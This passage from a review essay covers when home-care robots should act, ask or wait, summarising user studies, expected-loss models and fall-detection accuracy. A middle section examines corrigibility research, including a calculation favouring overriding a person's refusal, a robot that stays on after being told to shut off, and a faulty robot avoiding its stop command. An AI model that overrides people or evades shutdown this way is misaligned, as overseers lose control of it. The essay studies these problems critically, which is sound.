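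Ramnauth and colleagues illustrate the model with examples but do not test it on people. The model also has a weakness in care, because it treats the cost of help as largely independent of skill. A man who is relearning to use his hand after a stroke folds very slowly, so the formula calculates the most benefit from helping him, even though he also has the most to lose from missing practice. They do say that robots should be cautious about helping during rehabilitation, but a designer would have to add that caution to the formula separately.

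Sometimes the need for help is easier to recognise. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, the participants who wanted furniture to ask before it moved made exceptions. All four, who were in their seventies and eighties, welcomed a cart that would come unasked when both their hands were full. Two liked the idea of a medicine drawer that opens with a spoken reminder when a dose is due. But when the cart was to serve as a seat, one participant wanted it to come only on request.

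Four people watching videos can't establish a general preference, especially since the existing system's drawers were opened by pressing a button in a phone app and the participants had to imagine the rest. The exceptions still make sense, because a camera can detect full hands and a person can agree on a medication time in advance, so the robot doesn't have to guess what they want. It is much harder to tell whether someone would like to sit down.

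### What people found intrusive

*When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how persistently a robot should offer help. The 32 volunteers, aged 19 to 65, played nurses in a mock hospital storeroom. Each had to read a patient's details, collect suitable food, drinks and pills from three tables, and fill in a form at a fourth. None worked in a hospital, and the robot was their only source of help. The form required an identification code that only the robot could provide, so that everyone would speak to it at least once.

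Everyone did the task twice, once with each version of the robot. In the continuous version, it followed the volunteer closely and offered help whenever they turned or moved to another place without speaking. During a conversation, it also asked them to look at it. In the balanced version, it kept its distance unless the volunteer asked for it or the situation suggested they needed help. For example, if they turned towards it in silence, it might offer to come over. It answered questions whichever way they were facing.

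Volunteers rated the robot's intrusiveness on a five-point scale, answering questions about whether it had interrupted unnecessarily, invaded their personal space, intervened at inappropriate moments or failed to respect their autonomy.

| Average result | Continuous | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 1.91 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| Engagement score | 3.64 | 3.57 |
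| Messages from the robot | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Messages from the volunteer | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| Time taken, in seconds | 303 | 342 |

The continuous robot was more intrusive, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Yet 14 volunteers preferred it, 15 preferred the balanced robot and three had no preference. Those who preferred the balanced robot said that frequent interventions felt overbearing and made them feel less competent. Those who preferred the continuous robot agreed that it was more intrusive but valued its company in an unfamiliar place. Some people felt isolated with the balanced robot and had to do more of the talking and walking themselves.

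The continuous version of the robot produced only about two more messages per session than the other version, so its extra intrusiveness probably came more from where it stood, when it spoke and its demands for attention. Most volunteers found its closeness unnecessary and invasive. But the researchers changed all these behaviours together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

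The result may not carry over to a home. The volunteers spent five or six minutes on an unfamiliar task with nobody else to ask, which gave them good reason to want the robot nearby. An older woman making tea in her own kitchen has less reason to, and she would have to put up with it every day. But if she is lonely, she may value the company that some volunteers mentioned.

### How bad interruptions could make warnings fail

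In their 2019 position paper *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, Menon and Holthaus argue that a robot that annoys its user can also put her in danger. They start from reablement, the principle of helping people to do things rather than doing things for them. A robot designed this way tells the user that the oven is on but leaves her to switch it off, so its warning reduces the risk of fire only if she responds.

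This much follows from the robot's design, without an experiment. That design also limits the argument to robots that can only warn. A robot that can cut the oven's power can turn it off whether or not the user is listening.

Menon and Holthaus then claim that the user's response depends partly on the robot's "social credibility", which is how well it follows the social norms of its surroundings. A robot that interrupts too often or at bad moments loses credibility. They cite research on older people and carers, in which users said that reminders become irritating if the robot repeats them often, uses a mechanical voice or interrupts at a bad time. This research shows that bad interruptions annoy people, but they can still act on a reminder that annoys them.

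The next claim is that an annoyed user will switch the robot off or stop responding to it. The evidence comes mostly from vehicles. In one study, drivers wanted to be able to switch off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed that it would help. In another, when the automation did something unexpected, airline pilots tried to work out what was wrong with it. Menon and Holthaus infer that a user might likewise try to fix the robot instead of dealing with the oven. These analogies are plausible, but flying a plane is very different from using a robot in a kitchen.

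If all these claims hold, a robot that wears out a woman's patience with reminders about lunch may fail to get her attention when the oven is on. Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, in *How a Robot’s Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, tested part of this with 30 participants in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. While participants solved Sudoku puzzles, a robot interrupted them four times, first to say that the oven was on, then twice to say that power sockets in the kitchen were on, and finally to say that another robot was overheating in the bedroom. The researchers had told participants that they could choose whether to act.

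For some participants, the robot kept a suitable distance and began with "Excuse me?" For the others, it passed too close, looked down while interrupting and said "Hey!" It gave the warnings themselves in the same words. Menon, in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, reports how many people responded:

| Warning | Polite robot | Rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| Oven left on | 79% | 50% |
| Sockets on, second warning | 71% | 31% |
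| Other robot overheating | 79% | 56% |

Some people who responded to the rude robot only went to look and left the hazard alone. The differences were in the direction Menon and Holthaus predicted, but they called the study preliminary and claimed only a trend. Menon gives the group sizes as 15 and 15, although the percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 better. The largest of the four gaps was for the second socket warning. With groups of 14 and 16, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one experiment in fifteen.

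Menon says that participants considered the polite robot much more socially credible, but Holthaus and colleagues found no significant difference on their questionnaire scales. Likeability, for instance, averaged 3.96 for the polite robot and 3.58 for the rude one.

More importantly, the experiment varied how polite the robot was, not how often it interrupted. Both groups received four warnings, so it can't show that a month of trivial reminders makes people ignore a serious one. It does show that politeness doesn't guarantee a response, because about one person in five didn't respond to the polite robot's warning about the oven. People at home might respond more often, since the participants may have assumed, correctly, that somebody was watching the house.

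Menon and Holthaus propose that a robot should estimate how close the user is to disengaging and save its interruptions for what matters. It could lower its voice, show a message on its screen, or wait nearby until the user speaks first. In her practical guidance, Menon adds that it could drop minor alerts. But it is hard to decide which alerts are minor. Menon gives an offer of food or drink as an example of a routine interruption that the robot could omit, but for some people a reminder to drink is one of the main reasons to have a robot.

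### A robot that asks first in New Hampshire

Brian Marquis is one of those people. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story from 2026, describes how he and his wife Brenda, both 59, live with a Stretch robot they call Robbie. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair and looks after him, and the couple had struggled to find enough home carers. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs the robot as a pilot, funded by the National Institute on Aging.

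Robbie spends much of the day at its charging station and comes out several times. Before starting a workout, it asks Brian, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no." If he says yes, it plays an exercise video on its screen for him to follow, and if he says no, he misses one workout. Robbie also reminds him about medicine, lunch, water and his evening routine. A written care protocol on the couple's wall sets out what the robot should do.

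The protocol supplies some of the knowledge a robot lacks. Robbie doesn't have to guess that Brian forgets to wash, because the protocol includes washing prompts. They start only after Brian enters the bathroom, when he can act on them, and not while he is watching television. But the robot can't tell from the protocol why he refuses to exercise on a particular afternoon. For medicine, the laboratory plans to do more than prompt the patient. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* describes a robot that alerts a remote carer if the patient still hasn't taken the medicine after a few attempts.

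Brian says that the prompts "set me free almost". Brenda says that the robot saves her hours of work a day and lets her leave him at home while she shops for groceries. She used to order them online because she was afraid to be away for long. This is one family's account in a news story, without figures for how often Brian washes, eats or exercises with and without the robot, but it shows that frequent prompting can be very welcome. However, such reminders appealed to few of the potential users in Korchut and colleagues' survey, so a robot that suits Brian could irritate many other people.

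### Does constant help make people dependent?

Some researchers worry that people who welcome a robot's help will lose the ability to manage without it. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that too much assistance can lead users to hand over decisions, lose confidence and let their skills decline. In the worst case, users develop learned helplessness, where they stop trying because they no longer expect their efforts to make a difference. Andriella and colleagues consider help justified when it increases what a person can do, and a problem when it replaces the person's judgement or action.

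The mechanism is plausible, and they cite education research in which excessive automated support made learners more passive. But their case about assistive robots is mostly conceptual. Their elder-care example, a person who refused to sleep without a robotic seal called Paro, shows how attached someone can become to a robot, which is different from losing a skill.

What a person would do without help also affects whether it makes them dependent. Before the robot arrived, Brian didn't wash reliably by himself because he couldn't remember to. Now the robot prompts him and he does the washing himself. He depends on Robbie, but previously he depended more on Brenda. A robot that washed a healthy man who could easily wash himself would be a much better example of the dependence that Andriella and colleagues fear.

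Even doing a task for someone can be the right kind of help. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis can button her own shirt, but it takes her half an hour and leaves her hands aching. If she has a robot do it so that she can spend the morning painting, she becomes less independent in dressing but gains time for something she cares about. Kim and colleagues distinguish independence from self-determination, and she keeps her self-determination because she chose to rely on the robot. Making her button the shirt for practice would be a mistake unless she wanted to keep the skill.

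The worry is strongest for people who could recover or keep an ability by using it, such as the man relearning to use his hand. A robot may not detect the harm it does him. Andriella and colleagues point out that the usual measures of success, such as efficiency and whether the user complies, can improve as a person becomes more dependent. They recommend measuring confidence and retained skills over time. For Brian, the laboratory could sometimes delay the washing prompt by a minute and record whether he starts without it. If he often does, the robot is prompting him too soon.

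Dependence can also do harm when the robot goes away, even if its help was good. Andriella and colleagues want designers to plan for the robot's withdrawal and to help users rebuild their independence, but someone with dementia may not be able to regain it. Robbie is part of a research pilot, and a new Stretch costs nearly $30,000. If the pilot ends and the couple can't afford a replacement, they will again need the home carers they couldn't find before.

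## How can the choice between acting, asking and waiting be calculated?

A missed workout does Brian little harm, so Robbie can ask him first and do nothing if he says no. When the right choice is less obvious, a designer can put rough numbers on the possible downsides of each option and compare them. Researchers were already doing this for office software in the 1990s.

### Two thresholds for an email assistant

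*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people turn emails into calendar appointments. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its wording how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, then

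expected utility of acting = *p* × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (value of an unwanted action)

The formulas for doing nothing and for asking have the same form. Asking is usually a little worse than making the appointment if the user wants one, but less annoying than an unwanted calendar if the user doesn't. So as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the best choice typically changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

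The two thresholds depend on what the user is doing. Opening a calendar the user doesn't want is worse when they are absorbed in another task, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts. It should act on weaker evidence when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, without putting a value on every outcome.

LookOut could do little harm, and nothing got worse while the user considered its question, but danger can grow while a robot waits for an answer, as when a pan of oil is heating on the stove.

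### Adding the time an answer takes

A small model can include that delay. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. It measures losses in units of one needless interruption and uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *H* is the harm if nobody does anything.
- *C* is the cost of acting when there was no need.
- *a* is the cost of interrupting someone with a question.
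- *d* is the share of *H* that nobody can prevent any more by the time the answer arrives.

Assume for now that acting at once prevents all the harm, and that the person always answers correctly. The expected losses are then:

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − *p*)*C* |
| Ask | *a* + *pdH* |
| Ignore | *pH* |

A robot that acts loses something only if the danger wasn't real. One that asks always pays for the interruption, and if the danger is real it also loses whatever the delay has made unpreventable. Acting is better than asking when

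(1 − *p*)*C* < *a* + *pdH*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *C* − *a* < *p*(*C* + *dH*), and so

*p* > (*C* − *a*) / (*C* + *dH*)

Risk enters this rule through *p* and *H*, and urgency through *d*. Like urgency, *d* depends on the person as well as the danger.

Suppose that *H* is 1,000, *C* is 50 and *a* is 1. If the delay makes only a thousandth of the harm unpreventable, the robot should act without asking only when it is at least about 96% sure of the danger. If the delay makes nine-tenths of the harm unpreventable, the threshold drops to about 5%. The harm is equally bad in both cases, so the thresholds differ only because the robot has less time in the second.

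The next table keeps the same values of *C* and *a* and applies the model to three cases.

| Case | *p* | *H* | *d* | Loss if it acts | Loss if it asks | Loss if it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child running into the road | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 5 | 811 | 900 |
| Pan on the hob | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 35 | 1.3 | 300 |
| Scuffle between children | 0.1 | 100 | 0.05 | 45 | 1.5 | 10 |

The robot should stop the child at once. Asking the parents is almost as bad as doing nothing, because by the time they reply it is too late to prevent most of the harm. The exact value of *p* hardly matters here, since acting would still be best even if the robot were only 10% sure.

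In the pan example, asking has a far lower expected loss than acting or ignoring. But if the woman takes longer to answer, *d* rises, and once it passes about 11%, the robot should turn the hob off without asking.

In the scuffle, acting is the worst choice because the children are probably playing and don't need to be pulled apart. Asking a teacher is best, though watching a little longer, as some of the Karlsruhe visitors suggested, might be better still. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a similar choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, and treats silence as a chance to keep observing. If a few seconds of watching would show whether the fight was real, and only 2% of the harm became unpreventable in that time, the expected loss would be 0.2.

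These results resemble what many of the visitors wanted, but that isn't evidence for the model, because other numbers could give different answers. The model also assumes that the robot's action always works, which makes acting look better than it would be in practice. If Pepper reached the child in time in only half of cases, the expected loss from acting would be about 455, which is still better than asking, but by much less.

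### What the costs stand for

The model separates the two meanings of "risk" that seemed to divide the studies of what people want. *H* is the danger the robot finds, and *C* includes any danger it causes by acting wrongly. For example, a robot that brings the wrong tablets could do as much harm as the illness, and Yang and colleagues' participants wanted to fetch prescribed medication themselves. When there is plenty of time, increasing *C* from 50 to 1,000 raises the threshold for acting without asking from 96% to 99.8%.

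A larger *H* never raises the threshold. With *d* at 0.001, making *H* ten times larger lowers the threshold from 96% to 82%. So if people turn out to want more say about burning oil than about boiling milk when ten minutes remain, either *C* is larger for the oil or they want something that the model leaves out.

When *C* is no larger than *a*, a needless action bothers the person no more than a question would, so the robot should act without asking. This is one way to read "If it's safe, don't ask".

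The loss assigned to asking a question can also change the result. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares acting with asking for a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. In its worked example, a repair adds 1 to the loss, choosing the wrong one adds another 10, and a question adds 3. The human's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. A robot that diagnoses its failures correctly 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If it is right 80% of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The expected losses are equal when it is right 59% of the time. That threshold would rise to 82% if a question added only 1, and asking would never be worthwhile if a question added 10.

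In a home, *a* also depends on how recently the robot last interrupted. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a penalty for asking that is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds this penalty. This rule suits a shared task such as cooking, where a wrong guess matters little, but it would suit a safety robot badly. A robot that is 98% sure a pan is harmless has little uncertainty left, so it might not ask, even though a 2% chance of a fire still justifies a question.

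A robot could also learn from experience when a question is worth asking. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a policy for robots that explore, taking into account the surroundings, the robot's own ability and how useful human help is likely to be. In simulated and physical user studies, the policy improved performance and reduced the operator's workload. Exploration gives a robot many chances to get stuck and learn whether help was useful. A household robot may encounter a pan fire only once, so it would have little experience of such emergencies to learn from.

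### When the person may answer wrongly

Now suppose that the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. If the danger is real, a wrong "no" loses all the harm that was still preventable. If it isn't, a wrong "yes" leads to a needless action. The expected loss from asking becomes

*a* + *p*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*e*]*H* + (1 − *p*)*eC*

In the hob case, if the woman answers wrongly one time in five (*e* = 0.2), the loss from asking rises from 1.3 to about 68. About 60 of the extra 67 comes from the chance that she says to leave a dangerous pan alone. Acting without asking still has a loss of 35, so it is better than asking whenever she is wrong more than about one time in ten.

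Her mistakes can also be a reason not to act. In the scuffle, the same error rate raises the loss for asking from 1.5 to 12.4, while the loss for ignoring the children stays at 10, so the robot should say nothing. As a person's answers become less reliable, the robot does better to rely on its own best guess about whether to act.

The calculation can favour more than skipping the question. Suppose the robot has asked about the pan and the woman has said no. If she is wrong 20% of the time, her answer lowers the chance of danger from 30% to

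(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%

Obeying her now has an expected loss of about 97, compared with about 45 for turning the hob off anyway, so the robot should override her. It would also turn the hob off if she said yes, so her answer can't change what the robot does, and asking her wasted time.

A larger *H* makes this worse. If a fire would do ten times as much harm, the calculation favours acting without her whenever she is wrong more than about 1% of the time. Few people are that reliable, so a robot that followed the formula would seldom consult them when the possible harm was greatest.

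This happens because the formula uses the woman's "no" only as evidence about whether the pan is dangerous. It assigns the same penalty to a needless action whether she has forbidden it or has never heard of it. A designer could add a penalty for overriding her, which in this example would have to exceed about 52 to make the robot obey. Arithmetic can't determine whether any such number could represent her right to decide, because that is a question about when overriding is justified.

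*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a gentler response to human error, in which a robot that allows for mistakes sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys a command. Suppose the robot by the hob asks again after a "no" and obeys a second "no". If the woman's two answers are independent and each question causes the same small delay, the expected loss is about 27, compared with 68 for asking once and obeying, and 35 for acting at once.

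Her answers might not be independent, though. If she said no because she believes she turned the hob off, she will say no again. When the robot asks a second time, it has to tell her something new, such as that the pan is at 220 degrees.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

A robot can know exactly how hot the oil is but not whether the woman wants the hob off. She may be about to fry something. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of uncertainty. The paper is about advanced AI systems that might stop people from switching them off, but its mathematics applies to any machine that can either act or let a person decide.

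The game has one robot and one person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know the value *U* that a particular action has for her. It can take the action, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields zero. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational person allows the action only when *U* isn't negative. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets *U* when the action is good for her and zero when it is bad. If it acts at once, it gets *U* even when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse on average than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative.

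*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

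If Rob instead believes that the value lies between −10 and 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Rob still has a reason to ask, but a weak one.

The hob model becomes a simple version of this game if *a*, *d* and *e* are all zero. Turning the hob off is worth *H* if the danger is real and −*C* if it isn't. Asking is at least as good as any other choice when the answer is correct, immediate and takes no effort to get. The reason to defer weakens when questions are a burden, answers come too late or people make mistakes. The original game includes only the mistakes. It leaves out the effect of delay, so an action is worth just as much after the robot has waited for permission.

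### How human error weakens the reason

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler doesn't know when to press a big red button, so the car shouldn't offer one. (As they point out, this doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, who can judge the situation perfectly well.)

They also have a formula for people who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then, in slightly simplified notation,

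reason to defer = *σ*²*r* − |*μ*|*k*

Here *r* measures how much the person's likelihood of allowing an action increases as its value to her rises, and *k* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her choices closely reflect what is good for her. The second is large when the robot expects the action to be very good or very bad for her and she often overrules it. If the result is negative, the robot does better to follow its own best guess, which may be to act or to switch itself off.

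Suppose, in the hotel example, that Rob mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, with some fixed probability. How high that probability must be before Rob should stop asking depends on how uncertain it is about the hotel's value. If the value could be anything from −40 to 60, Rob should still ask unless it mishears more than about 30% of the time. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking becomes the better choice at an error rate of just over 1%. A confident robot has little to gain from asking, so even rare mistakes outweigh the benefit. Neth makes the general point that a noisy answer can remove the guarantee, even if Alice knows exactly what she wants.

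The kind of mistakes people make also matters. In the formula's main application, people err mostly when little is at stake, which may well be true of someone choosing between two brands of soup. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a simpler version in which the human is rational with a fixed probability, which is closer to *e*. A fixed error rate is more realistic for someone who mishears the robot or has forgotten the pan, because she is just as likely to be wrong about a fire as about soup. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

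Certainty removes a robot's reason to ask, so making it more certain doesn't solve the problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) showed that a machine helping people of limited rationality leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, even though it strengthens the robot's reason to defer. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

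### Other gaps in the guarantee

Even a perfectly rational person may not be the right one to decide if she and the robot know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

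| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say yes only when she has version 2.0, and the average value is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and legacy code can do little damage, so it doesn't need to ask before running it.

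In the kitchen, too, the robot knows how hot the pan is, and the woman knows whether she was about to use it. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone, which is a reason for the robot to report the temperature when it asks. But they also find that when only part of the information can be passed on, as in a short spoken warning, it can sometimes be best for the machine to defer less than it would with no communication at all.

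In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) list conditions under which a machine that learns people's values will shut down when it should. The person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the machine must know what the person has observed, but neither condition is safe to assume in a home.

The original game also lasts for a single round and assumes that asking questions carries no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. In one example, the game has a hundred rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut off. But by shutting off, the robot would also lose the chance to learn about the good action, so it stays on.

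Their remedy is to give people a second way to refuse: "don't do that, but stay on". In the kitchen, "leave the pan alone" and "switch yourself off" should be separate commands. Otherwise, the robot may treat "switch yourself off" as a clumsy way of saying "leave the pan alone".

When the calculation includes a penalty for asking, the best robot does not ask before every action. Freedman and Gleave imagine a robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would ask so often that nobody would keep it.

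Neth also objects to expected utility itself. The proof that free information never hurts assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A robot that instead gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid an answer because it could be misleading. Many people are cautious in this way and might want their robots to be too. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in many realistic problems, so robots have to approximate it, without the same guarantee.

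### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders. One version always obeys. Another uses the orders to work out what the person wants and does what seems best for her, even if that isn't what she ordered.

The best possible robot always obeys a person who never makes mistakes, but if she sometimes makes them, it does better than an obedient robot by sometimes disobeying her. For example, if a woman takes her tablets after lunch every day for a month and then one day asks for them before lunch, a robot that has learned her routine can suspect a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying her, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders what she wants.

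These results assume that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models, which chose among ten actions while the person's preferences depended on ten features of those actions. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed too often but still did better than one that always obeyed, but a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

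A household robot's model could easily lack such features. It might include fire, spoiled food and wasted time, but not the satisfaction of cooking one's own dinner or the embarrassment of needing help. If the woman refuses help for one of these omitted reasons, the robot can only interpret her refusal as a mistake. Each refusal then raises its estimate of *e*, which makes the calculation more favourable to overriding her, even though the fault is in the robot's model.

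Milli and colleagues propose that, for a trial period, the robot obey every order and record whether its model, given that order alone, would have chosen the same action. With the learning method they favour, the order and the model's choice should almost always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot that did this for ten orders performed better when its model lacked relevant features and just as well when it lacked none. They conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulated people, with no trials in homes.

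The error can also be in the robot's program. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it count a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases the robot can cause a disaster, and it does so whatever the person says, because it counts the disaster as a gain for her. The disaster happens 5% of the time and loses her 50, an average loss of 2.5. Since the most anyone can win is 2, she loses on average however well she plays.

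If the programmer instead makes the robot shut down on command, without weighing up whether it should, the person can win 0.9 on average. The command works because it doesn't depend on the part of the program that contains the error. Even then, a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. For a household robot, a stop command is most useful when the robot is the source of the danger, and it doesn't help with other dangers, such as a pan that is already smoking.

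### Limits that the calculation cannot outweigh

Some researchers would keep permission out of the calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* treats authorisation as a fixed limit, because a large enough benefit would outweigh any ordinary penalty. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission must not act on the world, though it may ask. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks a machine's goals, placing deference and keeping the off switch available above the reward for doing its task. The machine can't trade a higher-ranked goal for a lower one, however much harm it expects to prevent.

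A fixed limit stops the robot from overriding the woman merely because *H* is large or it rates her judgement as poor. But the limit also applies when the robot is right. A robot that needs permission for every action must ask the parents before it stops their child from running into the road, which raises the expected loss from 5 to 811. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) addresses a related difficulty by defining the right response to a shutdown request relative to the circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different situations.

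People can reduce how often the robot has to ask by giving permission in advance. The woman could authorise it to cut the power to the hob whenever the oil passes a certain temperature, but still require it to ask before ringing the fire service. The robot would then compare only the actions she has allowed.

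## Can a robot tell an emergency from an ordinary event?

The calculations so far used a known value of *p*, the chance that a danger is real. In practice, the robot has to estimate *p* from a camera, a microphone or a thermometer. Falls are a good test of how well machines can do this because they are common and serious, and researchers can check a recording afterwards to see whether one happened.

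### From a sensor reading to an alarm

Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, describe a fall detector that their company, Senecta, is developing. A thermal camera, which shows warm bodies but not faces, and a microphone run continuously in a bedroom. When a simple program detects a sudden sound together with movement, or a large movement alone, it sends a short clip starting three seconds earlier to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that can process video. It instructs the model to report a fall only if it is very certain that an upright person collapsed onto the floor. If the model reports a fall, the system asks aloud, "Are you okay?"

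Mistakes can happen at every step. If someone slides quietly to the floor while the room is busy, the first program may not react, so the model never receives a clip. The camera may not cover the floor behind the bed. The model may mistake a fall for a deliberate crouch. Even if it correctly reports that a woman is on the floor, the robot still can't tell from that report whether she is in danger or doing her exercises.

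A robot can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, and a designer who reduces one kind of error often increases the other. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a robot dog that treats a large drop in height within 1.2 seconds as a sign of a fall. It also reacts to lying down and to closed eyes, which could help it find someone who collapsed slowly, but people lie down and close their eyes every day. If a man dozes off on the sofa, the robot starts a 60-second safety check, and if he sleeps through it, the robot goes into emergency mode.

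### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a woman falls 10 times in 1,000 days. Her detector catches 95% of falls and raises one false alarm every ten days. (These numbers are an illustration.) Over the 1,000 days she gets 9.5 real alarms, on average, and 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 9%

A detector that caught every fall would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because 10 out of 110 is still about 9%. Reducing the false alarms to one every hundred days would raise the share to 49%. The share also depends on how often she falls. *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls per resident per year, or about 5 in 1,000 days. If she fell that often, only about 4% of the alarms would be real with the original false-alarm rate.

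A 9% chance of a fall is enough to justify some responses but not others. Asking the woman whether she is all right once every ten days is a small nuisance. Sending an ambulance each time would mean more than ten wasted trips for every real fall. Care staff who receive too many alerts may also stop taking them seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, tried to reduce alarm fatigue in a facility with 28 residents by combining fixed rules with a language model that can suppress, delay or check an alert.

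Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms, because it makes so many decisions. A detector that judges the scene every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, so if it mistakes 1% of ordinary moments for emergencies, it raises about 86 false alarms a day. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a detector that classified 95.5% of ordinary movement correctly still raised more than five false alarms an hour. *MicroNAS* (2025) reports a fall detector for people with a lower-limb amputation. In the laboratory, it caught 97% of falls and 87% of its alarms were real, but its developers estimate that it would raise 936 false alarms a day in daily life.

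Much lower false-alarm rates may be possible. *TaFall* (2026), which uses thermal sensing, reports a rate of 0.00126% in its own real-world trials. If the system made one decision every ten seconds, it would raise about one false alarm every nine days, close to the rate in the illustration.

### Fall detectors outside the laboratory

Fall detectors often get excellent results in the laboratory but perform worse in real use. The radar detector in *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* detected 13 of 14 falls without a false alarm. But Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, warned that detectors developed on simulated falls perform poorly on real-world data. The problem persisted in 2025, when Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, described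 a notable drop in performance when phone and watch detectors are used outside the laboratory, and said that soft falls remain hard to detect.

Junca and Junca tested the same fall detectors in a laboratory and in an occupied bedroom. A simple rule that looks for a rapid descent caught 94% of the laboratory falls, and a classifier trained on laboratory data caught all of them. Both gave false alarms on about 1% of the laboratory clips without a fall. In the bedroom, the rule raised 24 false alarms a day and the classifier raised 14.

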